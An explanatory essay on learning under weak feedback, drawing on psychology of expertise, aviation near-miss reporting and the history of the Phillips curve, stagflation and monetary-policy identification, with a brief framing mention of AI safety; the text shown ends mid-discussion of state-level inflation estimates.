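# How macroeconomics, counterterrorism and nuclear deterrence theory learn from weak feedback, and what carries over to AI safety

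## What weak feedback is and how a field can still learn

Feedback is the information people get about the results of their actions. Engineers and surgeons constantly use it to adjust how they work. Feedback is weak when results come too rarely, too late or too mixed with other causes to show whether a policy worked. Central banks, counterterrorism agencies and nuclear planners all face weak feedback in their most important decisions.

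People who get only weak feedback still have to make decisions, and they rely partly on doctrine, a shared belief about what works that guides an institution's choices. Strong feedback soon exposes a bad doctrine, but when feedback is weak, a doctrine can last for decades whether or not it is right, and the people who hold it may feel all along that experience is confirming it.

### How feedback fails

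Sometimes the outcome is rare. Suppose a government doubles its spending on airport screening and nobody attacks an airliner in the next five years. Very likely nobody attacked one in the five years before, either. The missing attack is a non-event, meaning an attack, war or disaster that did not happen and that someone cites as evidence that a policy prevented it. On its own, a non-event is almost as likely under a useless policy as under a useful one.

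Statistical offices publish a new inflation figure every month, so economists have plenty of data. The difficulty here is confounding, which means that the effect of a policy is mixed with the effects of other things that changed with it. A central bank might raise interest rates and see inflation fall a year or two later. By then, oil prices, wage settlements and the government's budget have also changed, and the bank raised rates in the first place because it expected prices to rise. To isolate the effect of the rate rise, an economist would need to know the counterfactual, which is what would have happened under a different policy, and nobody can observe that.

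Great powers have never fought a nuclear war with each other. The United States dropped atomic bombs on Japan in 1945, but Japan had none. Strategists have since held many doctrines of deterrence, which is preventing an action by threatening harm that outweighs its gain. Some of these doctrines contradict each other, but all have the same record of no nuclear wars.

AI safety is the effort to keep AI systems from causing serious harm through accidents, misuse or the pursuit of goals their makers did not intend. Like the other three fields, it has weak feedback, because companies and governments must already decide which precautions are enough even though the outcome practitioners fear most, people losing control of systems more capable than themselves, has not happened. Smaller failures do happen, but researchers disagree about how much people can learn about the worst failures from trial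 and error on smaller ones.

### What eighty quiet years are worth

The absence of disaster accumulates slowly as evidence. Suppose policy A leaves a 1% chance of disaster each year, policy B leaves a 2% chance, and each year's outcome is independent of the others. The probability of eighty years without a disaster is then about 0.45 under A (0.99^80) and about 0.20 under B (0.98^80). Eighty quiet years therefore favour A over B by only about 2.25 to 1, the ratio of the two probabilities.

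After eighty quiet years, an official who began undecided about whether the country was living with A's risk or B's would be about 69% confident that it was A's. A colleague who began with odds of 4 to 1 for B would still favour B by nearly 1.8 to 1. Starting from even odds, the country would need about 295 quiet years to reach 20 to 1 for A. The difference between the policies is nonetheless large, since over eighty years B carries an 80% chance of disaster and A carries 55%.

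Real officials have a harder task than the two in this example, who choose between two fixed, known rates. Real officials have to guess at the rates, which shift as weapons, adversaries and governments change.

### Why experience misleads

People who served during eighty uneventful years feel more confident than odds of 2.25 to 1 would justify. Psychologists have studied when such confidence deserves trust. Robin Hogarth distinguished between kind and wicked learning environments in 2001, and *The two settings of kind and wicked learning environments* (Hogarth, Lejarraga and Soyer, 2015) developed the distinction further. In a kind environment, feedback is plentiful and accurate and links each outcome to the judgment or action behind it, while in a wicked one it is poor, misleading or missing. The paper's opening example is a New York physician of the early twentieth century who was known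 for recognising typhoid fever in its early stages. He felt patients' tongues and predicted that they would develop typhoid, and he was always right because he was infecting them by not washing his hands between patients.

Hogarth and his co-authors compare the setting where people learn something with the setting where they apply it. They call the environment kind if the two match, apart from random noise. The settings can differ for a personnel manager who hires by test score. The manager never finds out how the rejected candidates would have performed. Those hired may get excellent mentors, which makes the test look better than it is. Or the local university may lower its standards, so that new applicants differ from the ones on whom the manager learned to trust the test. More data reduces noise but may not reduce these mismatches.

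Such mismatches are common in policy under weak feedback. A nuclear planner has to apply lessons from peacetime, and from crises that ended peacefully, to a war. A central bank that forecasts high inflation and acts to stop it changes the outcome it would need to check the forecast. This is the reverse of the typhoid doctor's problem, because the bank's action makes a good forecast look wrong.

In *Conditions for Intuitive Expertise* (2009), the psychologists Daniel Kahneman and Gary Klein report that they expected to disagree about expert intuition but mostly did not. Kahneman had spent much of his career running experiments in which intuition failed, while Klein had studied fire commanders whose intuition was often superb. They concluded that people develop skilled intuition only when their environment is regular enough to offer valid cues and they have adequate opportunity to learn them.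 A burning house probably gives signs before it collapses, and an experienced commander has seen many burning houses. A stock trader has plenty of practice but no comparable cues, because the price already reflects any public information that could predict it. Even the fire commander's practice doesn't cover a burning skyscraper with unexpected damage to the heat shielding of its supports.

By this standard much strategic judgment looks poor. Kahneman and Klein cite Philip Tetlock's long study of political experts, whose long-term forecasts of political events were no better than those of untrained newspaper readers. They also cite a 1992 review by James Shanteau, who sorted professions by whether experience produced real expertise. He found photo interpreters among the good performers and intelligence analysts among the poor ones. Both may work for the same government on the same adversary,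 which suggests that the difference lies in their tasks. Photo interpreters can rely on stable cues to pick out an object, but such cues are mostly missing when analysts predict what a foreign leader will do with it.

The experts also can't tell by introspection which sort of judgment they are making. Confidence often reflects how well the evidence fits together, regardless of its quality, so weak and repetitive evidence can make people very confident.

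Organisations are also prone to what *Organizational Learning* (Levitt and March, 1988) describes as superstitious learning, in which people feel strongly that they have learned something but are mistaken about how their actions connect to the outcomes. It flourishes where the outcome would have been much the same whatever anyone did. An organisation that succeeds every year credits its current routines and stops trying others, so early and fairly arbitrary choices become settled practice. One that fails every year keeps switching routines without finding one that works. A security agency in a country that few people want to attack succeeds every year, so almost any routine will seem to it to work.

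Even a disaster often doesn't settle whether a policy was right. Levitt and March observe that when a policy fails, its advocates tend to think it wasn't pursued vigorously enough, while its opponents conclude that the policy was wrong. A doctrine can therefore survive both the quiet years, which its supporters count as success, and the disaster, which they take as a reason to pursue it harder.

Two distortions affect even people with no policy to defend. The first is a selection effect, which arises when the cases we observe are not a fair sample of all cases. Hogarth and his colleagues give the example of failed entrepreneurs, who disappear from view, so anyone who looks only at surviving firms will overrate a new firm's chances. Police likewise know about the plots they discovered, which may differ from those that went undiscovered. The second is hindsight bias, the tendency to see an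 outcome as more predictable once it is known. An investigator who reads the files after an attack knows which of many warnings was the real one, so it stands out as it could not have before the attack. Levitt and March list a related error, overestimating the probability of events that occurred. If people do this with disasters, they presumably do it with peace too, and come to think that eighty years of peace were inevitable.

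### Stretching scarce experience

A field can still learn under these conditions. *Experiencing the Improbable*, a later framework for research on the subject, distinguishes between using a rare event to estimate a probability and trying to make sense of its particular features. The eighty-year calculation takes the first approach, which hardly works when there are few or no events. With the second, researchers can learn a good deal from a single event.

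*Learning from samples of one or fewer* (March, Sproull and Tamuz, 1991) reviews how organisations learn from rare events. One strategy is to experience each event more richly, by collecting more details and asking more people, with different interests, what they think happened. A single plane crash provides hundreds of facts about how the crew, mechanics and controllers behaved. Another strategy is to simulate experience, using near misses, which are events that could have become disasters but did not, and imagined histories of things that might have happened.

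Even a detailed study of one event may not show what caused it. Michal Tamuz, a co-author of the 1991 paper, writes in *Understanding Accident Precursors* (2004) that it can be hard to tell whether a condition that preceded an accident helped to cause it or was there by coincidence. Disputes over who must pay for the damage can obscure the causes further.

Near misses help because there are more of them. Suppose that under the two earlier policies near misses are ten times as common as disasters, so that A produces one in 10% of years and B in 20%. If near misses occurred in eight of eighty years, the evidence would favour A by about 19 to 1, compared with 2.25 to 1 from the absence of disasters alone. This gain depends on the ratio of near misses to disasters being the same under both policies. If A is safer because it catches trouble late, just before the harm, it might produce as many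 near misses as B, and counting them would not help tell the policies apart.

*How Near-Misses Influence Decision Making Under Risk* (Dillon and Tinsley, 2008) argues that organisations find it harder to learn from near misses, where chance helped to avert failure, than from obvious failures. *Airlines Learn From Accident Close Calls, Room for Improvement Still Needed* (Claims Journal, 2015) describes a Boeing 737 that came to a stop near a gas station after its pilots made a steep, fast "slam dunk" approach to a runway that was short for such an aircraft. The same approach had worked before, and each earlier landing could be taken as proof that it was safe or as evidence that crews had been lucky.

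American aviation has gone further than most fields in deliberately collecting reports of near misses. Its Aviation Safety Reporting System, which a contractor runs for NASA with money from the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), takes voluntary, confidential reports from pilots, controllers and others. A pilot who reports a possible violation of the rules gets limited immunity, and the FAA will not suspend that pilot's certificate over it. Retired pilots and controllers read the reports and look for patterns. Tamuz points out that because reporting is voluntary, a change in the number of reports doesn't reliably show whether flying has become safer. This is another selection effect, so the reports are useful for what they describe rather than for how many there are.

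Analysts noticed that skilled pilots had almost lost control in the turbulent wake of Boeing 757s, even though they were following at the prescribed distance. The analysts had no authority to change the rules, and their warning never reached the right officials at the FAA. The agency took no corrective action until wake turbulence had led to several accidents.

Imagined histories depart further from real events than near misses do. War games, in which people play the decision-makers in an invented conflict, are one organised form. Levitt and March think such histories can draw on richer and less politically polarised interpretations than real disasters do, but that making things up introduces errors. The size of those errors depends on what the designers know. Hogarth and Soyer had people sample outcomes from processes whose odds the experimenters had set, and the participants' judgments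 became quite accurate on problems that people usually get wrong. Nobody can build the same exercise for nuclear war, because nobody knows what odds to use.

An organisation may also agree on a false lesson. March and colleagues treat agreeing on an interpretation and getting it right as separate goals that organisations have to balance, and they warn that the methods they observed guarantee neither. Later researchers call a lesson reliable if it is shared and stable, and valid if it is useful for understanding, prediction and control. *The Politics of Learning from Rare Events* examines what four groups of actors learned after the ferry Estonia sank in 1994, and finds that their lessons were most often only partly valid and partly reliable. It does not count this as a failure, because actors in conflict paid attention to different aspects of the sinking. That view has some merit, because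 when results cannot correct a consensus, a dissenter may be the only check on it, and an institution that values a single agreed lesson will tend to lose its dissenters.

Three questions help in judging a doctrine that people held under weak feedback. The first is what could have shown it wrong. If its supporters would have counted quiet as success and disaster as a reason to try harder, nothing could have, and their confidence is worth very little as evidence. The second is who was free to say it was wrong. The pilots had a promise that reporting would not get them grounded, but a staff economist or a war planner may have had no such promise. The third is whether speaking up changed the belief, the decisions, or only the wording of the manual.

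## Stagflation and the end of the Phillips-curve trade-off

Around 1960, economists began to estimate how much inflation a country would have to accept in return for low unemployment. Twenty years later, they largely agreed that no such trade-off could last. According to the usual history, stagflation refuted the earlier view. During the 1970s the United States had high inflation and high unemployment together, which the trade-off had seemed to rule out. If that is right, macroeconomists learned a large lesson from weak feedback. Much of this history is accurate, but historians still dispute what officials originally believed.

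### The curve and the menu

A. W. Phillips, an economist at the London School of Economics, compared British wages and unemployment over almost a century. Phillips (1958), in *The Relation between Unemployment and the Rate of Change of Money Wage Rates*, reasoned that employers bid wages up quickly when few people are out of work, while wages fall only slowly in bad times because workers resist cuts. He fitted this curve to the years 1861–1913, with both quantities in percent:

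wage growth = 9.638 × unemployment^(−1.394) − 0.9

The curve gives wage growth of 8.7% a year at 1% unemployment, 2.8% at 2% and about zero at 5.5%. Phillips assumed productivity grows by 2% a year, which lets employers raise wages by that much without raising prices. On that assumption, prices would be stable at an unemployment rate of a little under 2.5%.

The curve also fitted years that Phillips had not used to draw it. Between 1925 and 1929, unemployment averaged 10.94% and wages fell by 0.60% a year, close to the 0.56% fall that the curve predicted. Most of the 1950s also lay close to the curve, once he allowed seven months for wages to respond. In 1951 and 1952, wages rose much faster than the curve predicted because import prices had pushed up the cost of living. Phillips had included that exception in his hypothesis, and he called his conclusions tentative.

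In *Analytical Aspects of Anti-Inflation Policy* (1960), the MIT economists Paul Samuelson and Robert Solow tried the same exercise on American data. They admitted that at first sight there were "points all over the place", but a pattern appeared when they set aside the 1930s and the early years of the First World War, though it had shifted upward since the 1940s. From it they drew what they called a menu of choice. Prices would be stable at about 5.5% unemployment, while 3% unemployment would come with inflation of about 4.5% a year.

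They described these numbers as guesses about the next few years and warned that the menu would probably change after that, because policy itself might shift it. A slack economy might improve the menu by lowering people's expectations of inflation, or worsen it by leaving some workers unemployable. They had no evidence either way and declined to judge.

Samuelson and Solow also doubted that existing data could separate inflation caused by too much spending from inflation caused by unions and firms pushing up wages and prices. A government could find out by deliberately holding down demand and seeing how much unemployment it took to stop prices rising, which they saw as a vast experiment with serious consequences for people's welfare. The United States ran a very similar experiment twenty years later.

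### A prediction made in advance

Before the stagflation of the 1970s, Edmund Phelps and Milton Friedman argued that the trade-off would disappear if a government tried to exploit it. Phelps (1967) assumed in *Phillips Curves, Expectations of Inflation and Optimal Unemployment over Time* that the whole curve moves up by one percentage point for each extra point of inflation people expect. Friedman (1968) explained in *The Role of Monetary Policy* why this might happen. If a central bank expands the money supply to bring unemployment down to 3%, spending rises and firms raise prices before wages. Labour becomes cheaper for them, so they hire more. Workers take the jobs because they still judge wages by the old price level. When they notice that prices have gone up, they demand more pay, and unemployment drifts back up. The bank can hold unemployment at 3% only by surprising people again with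 still faster inflation.

Economists write this expectations-augmented Phillips curve as:

inflation = expected inflation − a × (unemployment − natural rate)

The natural rate is the unemployment rate at which inflation matches what people expected, so inflation has no tendency to rise or fall. The number a measures how strongly unemployment affects inflation. Suppose a is 0.5, the natural rate is 6%, and people expect inflation to be the same as last year. If the government holds unemployment at 4%, the last term adds 0.5 × 2 = 1 point to inflation every year. Starting from 2%, inflation is 3% after one year, 4% after two and 12% after ten.

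Getting inflation back to 2% would then take, for example, five years of 10% unemployment, with inflation falling two points a year. The boom lowered unemployment by two points for ten years and the slump raises it by four points for five, so in this simple model the country gains no employment over the fifteen years. Phelps noted that if expected inflation fed less than fully into actual inflation, some lasting trade-off would remain, but a worse one than the short-run curve implied.

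Phelps also explained why earlier studies had found a fairly stable curve. Expected inflation had varied only over a small range, so those studies averaged several nearby curves into one. In Friedman's view, Phillips had implicitly assumed a world where everyone expected stable prices whatever happened. A curve estimated in such a world could fit new data for decades and still fail as soon as a government used it to justify steady inflation. A learning environment is wicked when, as here, the conditions in which people learn something don't match those in which they apply it.

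Delayed feedback made the problem worse. Friedman guessed that the first effects of unexpected inflation last two to five years and that full adjustment takes a couple of decades. A central bank would first see unemployment fall, as the trade-off implied, and the harm would come later. Friedman also warned that nobody had a method for measuring the natural rate accurately.

### What officials believed in the 1970s

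Arthur Burns, who chaired the Federal Reserve (the Fed, the American central bank) for most of the 1970s, observed that inflation was almost as high in the first half of 1971, when unemployment was 6%, as in 1969, when unemployment averaged 3.5%. Uneasy Money's *Arthur Burns and How Things Fell Apart in the 1970s* (2019) reproduces the passage, in which Burns concludes that market forces no longer restrain wages and prices in a recession and blames a comparatively new "cost-push" inflation. Both inflation and unemployment later went higher. Consumer prices rose by about 11% in 1974 and 9% in 1975, when unemployment averaged 8.5%. Inflation eased, then reached 13.5% in 1980 with unemployment above 7%, although on the 1960 menu 5.5% unemployment was enough to keep prices stable.

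*The Evolution of Economic Understanding and Postwar Stabilization Policy* (Romer and Romer, 2002) reconstructs what policymakers thought from the president's annual economic reports, the minutes of the Fed's policy committee and the Fed staff's forecasts. Romer and Romer preferred these sources to memoirs because hindsight colours memoirs. In their account, officials came to believe in a permanent trade-off between inflation and unemployment in the early 1960s but had accepted the Friedman–Phelps view by the 1970s. Policy stayed loose for much of that decade because officials greatly underestimated the natural rate of unemployment and doubted that unemployment would bring inflation down without unacceptable hardship. They turned to wage and price controls instead.

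The equation suggests how those two mistakes could reinforce each other. With a natural rate of 6%, unemployment of 6% leaves inflation unchanged, which is roughly what Burns saw in 1971. An official who thought the natural rate was 4% would have expected inflation to fall by a percentage point a year. When it didn't, the official could conclude either that the natural rate was higher or, as Burns did, that unemployment had stopped slowing inflation.

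Romer and Romer also found that the Fed had earlier held a sounder view. In 1958 its chairman, William McChesney Martin, told colleagues that renewed inflation might cut the number of unemployed from five million to four million for a while, but that more people would then be out of work for a long time. Friedman made a similar argument ten years later and gave it a theoretical basis.

Studies differ on how much better officials could have done with the numbers they had. The economist Athanasios Orphanides studied estimates of the output gap, the difference between what an economy produces and what it could produce without adding to inflation. Official figures in the 1970s exaggerated how much the economy could produce, so it seemed to have a lot of room to grow. Orphanides put the figures available at the time into the Taylor rule, a later formula for setting interest rates from inflation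 and the output gap, and got rates not very different from the ones the Fed had chosen. Romer and Romer's comparison is much less favorable to the Fed of the 1970s. They estimated how the Fed behaved after 1979 and found that the later chairmen, facing the same inflation, would have set inflation-adjusted interest rates nearly four percentage points higher.

Nelson (2022), in *How Did It Happen?*, blames doctrine rather than measurement. He argues that policymakers in both the United States and Britain held a nonmonetary view of inflation, in which restraining demand was neither effective nor necessary. Burns's statement fits this explanation better than Orphanides's. Better estimates of spare capacity would not have helped much if the chairman believed that spare capacity had little effect on prices. But his words can be read in more than one way. Thomas Sargent, in his commentary on Romer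 and Romer's *The Evolution of Economic Understanding and Postwar Stabilization Policy*, cites three economists who conclude from other quotations that Burns understood the natural rate perfectly well. They think he felt trapped, because the public already expected inflation and disappointing that expectation would have caused a recession.

### Models that fitted and failed

In 1976 Robert Lucas turned the Friedman–Phelps argument into a general objection to how economists gave policy advice. Economists estimated equations from past data and used them to forecast the effects of a new policy. Lucas pointed out that the equations partly reflect how people behaved under the old policy. If the policy changes, people have reason to behave differently, and the old equations no longer apply.

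Suppose, in the earlier example, that inflation has averaged 2% for a generation and everyone expects 2%. With a = 0.5 and a natural rate of 6%, a statistician will find that inflation equals 5 − 0.5 × unemployment. This equation fits the data perfectly and implies that the government could hold unemployment at 4% permanently with inflation of only 3%. A government that tries this gets 3% inflation in the first year, but then people expect 3% and inflation rises to 4%. More data from the old regime would not have revealed the error, because expectations never changed in those years.

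Lucas and Sargent went further in a 1978 conference paper, criticizing the Keynesian models that governments used to manage total spending, which were derived from the work of John Maynard Keynes. They argued that policy in the 1970s was so inflationary that, according to these models, average unemployment should have been the lowest of any decade since the 1940s. Instead, it was the highest since the 1930s.

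This is powerful evidence against a permanent trade-off, but it assumes that nothing else was pushing inflation and unemployment up together, as an oil shock can. Phillips himself made an exception for rapidly rising import prices, so the failure of a simple trade-off in 1974 doesn't by itself establish that expectations were the cause.

### Oil, and a consensus that may not have existed

Blinder and Rudd (2013), in *The Supply-Shock Explanation of the Great Stagflation Revisited*, defend the view that supply shocks caused most of the stagflation. Inflation reached double digits twice, in 1973–74 and in 1978–80. Blinder and Rudd attribute both spikes to food and energy prices, and the first also to the removal of price controls. They find that revised data and newer statistical methods leave the explanation largely intact, and they reject several arguments that monetary policy was responsible.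 Barsky and Kilian (2000), in *A Monetary Explanation of the Great Stagflation of the 1970s*, object that other industrial commodities had already surged before oil did in 1973–74. That order suggests that a worldwide boom in demand was raising commodity prices generally, which would make the oil price partly a result of loose monetary policy rather than an outside event.

The supply-shock account is most convincing for the spikes. It explains less well the puzzle of 1971, which came two years before the oil embargo and which an upward shift in expectations explains easily. Both accounts can be partly right. But if shocks caused the spikes, the most dramatic evidence against the old doctrine was weaker than it looked, because some of what seemed to vindicate Friedman and Phelps was the effect of oil producers' actions.

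The Oxford economist James Forder objects more radically that hardly anyone held the doctrine that events supposedly refuted. His book *Macroeconomics and the Phillips Curve Myth* finds almost no sign, in the theoretical literature or in policymaking, that the trade-off promoted inflationary policy. His *Economists on Samuelson and Solow on the Phillips curve* adds that economists in the 1960s did not read the 1960 paper as advocating inflation. Goodhart's *Macroeconomics and the Phillips Curve* summarises the charge as being that economists who followed Friedman and Phelps misstated earlier work.

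The text of the 1960 paper gives Forder a good deal of support. Sargent also supports him on this point, though he had every reason to prefer the standard story. He quotes cautious passages by "Professors X and Y" before revealing that they are Samuelson and Solow. In these passages he finds the idea that expectations shift the Phillips curve, and a hint of the Lucas critique. He also mentions models in which the Fed learns from the data by methods much like Samuelson and Solow's and would have stopped trying to exploit the curve by the early 1970s, well before the worst inflation.

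Some evidence suggests that belief in a permanent trade-off was real. Friedman called it widespread in 1968, although he was describing his opponents. Romer and Romer find the belief in official documents of the early 1960s. Humphrey's (1986) history of the curve also says that it was widely interpreted as a lasting menu of policy choices, but Forder distrusts retrospective accounts. Magness, in *Historical Revision and the alleged “myth” of an exploitable Phillips Curve*, suspects the revisionists of trying to distance Samuelson from an embarrassing episode. Another critic, in a review of *Macroeconomics and the Phillips Curve Myth*, objects that forecasters still use the curve, which is true but isn't evidence of what anyone believed in 1965.

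It seems most likely that some American officials believed in a lasting trade-off for part of the 1960s, but that this was never the settled view of the economists who presented the Phillips curve as a menu of policy choices. That belief probably explains little of the policy of the 1970s, since even Romer and Romer say officials had accepted the idea of a natural rate of unemployment by then. Sargent remembers academics accepting it more slowly, with the older policy economists in his departments doubting it well into the decade.

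### The successors' own tests

Friedman's remedy was for the central bank to announce a steady growth rate for the money supply, perhaps 3 to 5% a year, and keep to it. The proposal relied on the empirical claim that the public's demand for money is highly stable apart from the effects of monetary policy. He thought choosing a measure of money mattered much more than which one the bank chose.

Under its new chairman, Paul Volcker, the Fed targeted the money supply from October 1979 to October 1982. Manhattan Institute's *Money Still Matters* recounts how Benjamin Friedman (not Milton Friedman) and Kenneth Kuttner showed in 1992 that previously strong links between money and economic activity had weakened considerably during the 1980s. The relationship had looked reliable in historical data but failed in the decade after the Fed started to use it, much as the Phillips curve had.

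Volcker's campaign against inflation also tested rational expectations, the assumption that people use all available information, including what they know about policy, and make no systematic errors. Friedman and Phelps had assumed that people adjust their expectations gradually to past inflation, so disinflation reduces output and employment. Sargent notes that under rational expectations, some path of policy ends inflation without these losses if people foresee it, even if firms change wages and prices only at intervals. Angry Bear's *Inflation Expectations, Credibility and Paul Volcker* (2014) recalls, as an impression of the time, a hope that a firm enough public commitment would make disinflation nearly painless.

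Unemployment reached 10.8% at the end of 1982 as inflation fell. Goodfriend and King (2005) put the cumulative loss from the disinflation at about 20% of output by traditional calculations, still far less than economists had predicted. Laurence Ball's *What Determines the Sacrifice Ratio?* cites a calculation by Gregory Mankiw that uses a 6.7-point fall in inflation between 1981 and 1985 and a natural unemployment rate of 6%. With a = 0.5, the equation used earlier would imply 13.4 point-years of extra unemployment, where a point-year is one additional percentage point for one year. Official unemployment rates for 1982–85 exceeded the 6% natural rate by a total of about ten point-years. The simple equation with backward-looking expectations was therefore fairly close, and the hope that inflation could be reduced without extra unemployment was badly wrong.

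Defenders of rational expectations explained the lost output by arguing that people did not believe Volcker. Goodfriend and King report that economists commonly credit Volcker's credibility for keeping the losses below the forecasts, but they themselves think the losses were large because he lacked it. Unless someone measures credibility separately, it can explain either small or large losses. Erceg and Levin made the idea more precise with a model in which people are rational but cannot tell at first whether a policy change will last, and learn gradually from what the central bank does. The model reproduces the path of output and inflation quite well, and its total output loss is close to the estimated one. It is a serious repair to the theory, but Erceg and Levin made it after the outcome was known.

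Samuelson and Solow said in 1960 that if holding down demand steadied prices with few job losses, that would be strong evidence that excess demand caused inflation, whereas considerable unemployment would point strongly to cost-push. They expected something in between. By their standard, the Volcker years favour cost-push, which was Burns's view, although holding down demand did eventually stop the inflation. But disinflation would also cause high unemployment if expectations adjusted slowly, so the result does not distinguish cost-push from the Friedman–Phelps account. It was also not a clean experiment, because if Blinder and Rudd are right, some of the inflation would have gone away as the shocks passed.

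### Why the doctrine could fall

*Postwar Macroeconomics* (Gordon, Okun and Stein, 1980) includes Robert Gordon's judgment that most shifts in economic opinion trace back to events. In this case the events were unusually visible, because the government published inflation and unemployment figures every month and anyone could compare them with the specific combinations the Phillips curve had offered. Officials could dispute the causes of the 1975 stagflation but could not deny that it had occurred.

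Visible failure alone was not enough, since Burns saw the numbers in 1971 and concluded that the economy had changed. It also mattered that a rival explanation was already in print. Friedman and Phelps had predicted what would happen if governments pushed unemployment too low, so nobody could accuse them of fitting a theory to the 1970s afterwards. *Misconceptions about Milton Friedman's 1968 Presidential Address* (Conversable Economist, 2018) reports Nelson's point that Friedman had outlined the idea before the speech. Friedman, Phelps and Lucas were university professors and did not need the Fed's permission to disagree with it. Friedman gave his warning as president of the American Economic Association.

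Even with these advantages, twelve years passed between Phelps's article and Volcker's change of policy. Romer and Romer find that officials kept policy very tight after 1979 because they now thought that the natural rate was fairly high and that only slack would bring inflation down.

Inflation then stayed low for two decades, which seemed to confirm the new doctrine but may have been partly luck. Sargent pointed to evidence that the shocks hitting inflation had grown much larger while Burns was chairman and had since shrunk. Smaller shocks would have made inflation easier for any central bank to control.

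## Natural experiments in macroeconomics

To tell how much of the low inflation after 1982 was luck, economists need to know how a central bank's interest rate changes affect output and prices. Simply comparing rate changes with what output did next can mislead them. The Fed cut rates sharply in 2008 because it saw a severe downturn coming, so that comparison would suggest that rate cuts cause recessions. *Identification in Macroeconomics* (Nakamura and Steinsson, 2017) gives this example in its guide to the methods economists have found for getting around the problem.

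### Friedman's thermostat

Milton Friedman compared a good central bank to a thermostat. On cold days the furnace burns more oil to keep the house at the same temperature. Someone who saw only the records would find no relation between oil burned and indoor temperature, and might conclude that the furnace does nothing. The blog post *The success of monetarism and the death of the correlation* quotes Friedman's view that the Fed seemed to acquire such a thermostat around 1985, along with the economist Nick Rowe's version of the furnace example.

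Suppose that inflation each year, in percent, is:

inflation = 2 + shock − 0.5 × rate rise

If each extra point on the interest rate lowers inflation by half a point, a central bank that foresees every shock and raises rates by twice its size will hold inflation at exactly 2%, and its rate changes will have no correlation with inflation. If the bank raises rates only by the size of the shock, inflation will be 2 + 0.5 × shock. A statistician will then find that each extra point on the interest rate goes with half a point more inflation, even though raising rates lowers inflation.

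The Phillips curve has the same problem. A central bank that offsets every boom and slump in demand leaves only supply shocks, which push inflation and unemployment up together. The measured curve then looks flat or slopes the wrong way, however strongly unemployment affects prices. Vansteenberghe (2026), in *Seventy Years of Identifying the Phillips Curve and the Policy Rule*, adds that the bank's behaviour is just as hard to measure. In the standard model, inflation stays stable because of how the bank would react if inflation got out of control, and nobody observes that reaction while inflation is stable.

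Many researchers have tried statistical control, in which they predict the interest rate from recent output, inflation and a few other series, and treat whatever the prediction misses as a random change in policy. September 2001 shows how this can fail. The Fed cut its target rate by half a point on 17 September, before markets reopened after the terrorist attacks. None of the series in a typical model had moved yet, so a researcher using that model would treat the cut as random and attribute to it any unusual weakness in the following months, including any caused by the attacks.

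A better source of evidence is a natural experiment, an event outside the researcher's control that changes a policy for reasons unrelated to the outcome studied. The effects of large events are hard to isolate because other things usually change at the same time. The Fed doubled the reserves that banks had to hold in 1936–37, and industrial production then fell by 33% in a year. Milton Friedman and Anna Schwartz compared this and their other cases to the crucial experiments of physics. But the government also tightened its budget sharply in 1937, and Keynesians had long cited the same recession as proof that fiscal policy is powerful.

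Michael Mussa's evidence from the end of fixed exchange rates is much cleaner. The Bretton Woods system, under which governments held their currencies at fixed rates, broke down in February 1973. The real exchange rate between the United States and Germany, which adjusts for prices in the two countries, then became more than four times as variable as in the previous two years. If money affected nothing real, a purely monetary change could not have done this. The argument requires only that no other influence on the real exchange rate jumped in the same month. Imbalances between the countries had built up over several years and negotiations had lasted more than a year, but neither changed abruptly that February. Nakamura and Steinsson call evidence of this kind incontrovertible. However, it concerns relative prices, and a central bank can't use it to estimate how many jobs will be lost if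 it raises interest rates.

### Reading the Fed's records

In *Does Monetary Policy Matter?*, Romer and Romer (1989) searched the Fed's records for episodes after the Second World War in which the Fed tightened policy to bring inflation down. They found six and later added a seventh. Unemployment rose sharply after all seven.

Critics doubted the choice of dates. Anyone who reads old minutes knowing that a recession followed may be influenced by hindsight, and few people will repeat months of archival work to check. Kevin Hoover and Stephen Perez pointed out that the dates fall suspiciously close to oil shocks. Such coincidences would tend to average out over hundreds of episodes, but seven are too few for that.

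*Narrative and VAR approaches to monetary policy* (Leeper, 1997) raised another doubt. If earlier data could predict the dates, the Fed was probably reacting to the economy after all. The Romers replied by repeating Leeper's analysis seven times, leaving out a different date each time and checking whether the model could predict it. It never could, which suggests that the original model had fitted noise. This is a good answer to Leeper, but it doesn't resolve the doubt about oil shocks.

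In 2004 the Romers tried a method with many more observations. A rate change misleads researchers only if the Fed made it in response to what it expected to happen to the economy, and the Fed's staff record these expectations in confidential forecasts. The Romers therefore subtracted the part of each rate change that the forecasts could explain. The remainder reflects such things as a new chairman's distaste for inflation, political pressure or a changed theory of how the economy works. The estimated effects on industrial production and unemployment were about six times as large as those from standard statistical models applied to the same central bank.

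In *Does Monetary Policy Matter?*, Romer and Romer (2023) extended the search to 1946–2016, judged that another such episode had probably begun in 2022, and expected inflation and output in 2023 and 2024 to be substantially lower than they would otherwise have been. Inflation did fall, but output grew by nearly 3% in each year. The forecast looks wrong about output, though a defender can say that growth would have been even faster without the rate rises. A forecast of a difference from a counterfactual is hard to score, even when it is made in advance.

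### Half an hour around an announcement

Financial markets record thousands of prices at precise times. The Fed's policy committee announces its decisions after eight scheduled meetings a year. Prices already reflect everything publicly known about the economy by then, so if interest rates jump in the thirty minutes around the announcement, the announcement almost certainly caused it. Using this window, Nakamura and Steinsson found that a surprise in the announcement moves interest rates for several years ahead. Inflation-adjusted rates move about as much as ordinary ones, and expected inflation hardly changes. Monetary policy therefore changes the real cost of borrowing.

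These surprises are small, and hundreds of other things affect output over the following year, so the method provides little direct evidence about output. Nakamura and Steinsson reply that economists disagree only about whether monetary policy can move real interest rates and other relative prices. In all the main models, output responds once those prices move. This establishes the direction of the effect on output fairly well but not its size.

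A more difficult objection is that the announcement also gives people new information about the economy. When the Fed raises rates unexpectedly, professional forecasters raise their predictions of growth, although higher rates should lower them. Presumably they infer that the Fed has seen signs of strength. The measured response then combines the effect of higher rates with the effect of optimism. Nakamura and Steinsson accept the objection and include this second effect in their model. They conclude that studies of surprises probably understate the effect of ordinary, expected policy, because expected moves reveal nothing new.

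### Fifty states under one central bank

Regions of one country share a central bank, which can't set a separate interest rate for each region. When oil prices collapsed in the mid-1980s, Texas went into recession while unemployment kept falling in most other states. If high unemployment lowers inflation, prices in Texas should have risen more slowly than elsewhere.

Hazell, Herreño and colleagues (2022), in *The Slope of the Phillips Curve*, made this comparison for the whole country. No official price indexes for states existed, so they built them from the individual prices that government staff had recorded in shops and other outlets from 1978 to 2018, with a gap of 26 months in the late 1980s. They concentrated on things people buy where they live, such as restaurant meals. Firms may set one national price for goods that they ship everywhere, and such prices would hide any effect of local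 unemployment. The basic equation, leaving out an adjustment for relative prices, is:

state inflation = state constant + quarter constant − ψ × state unemployment a year earlier

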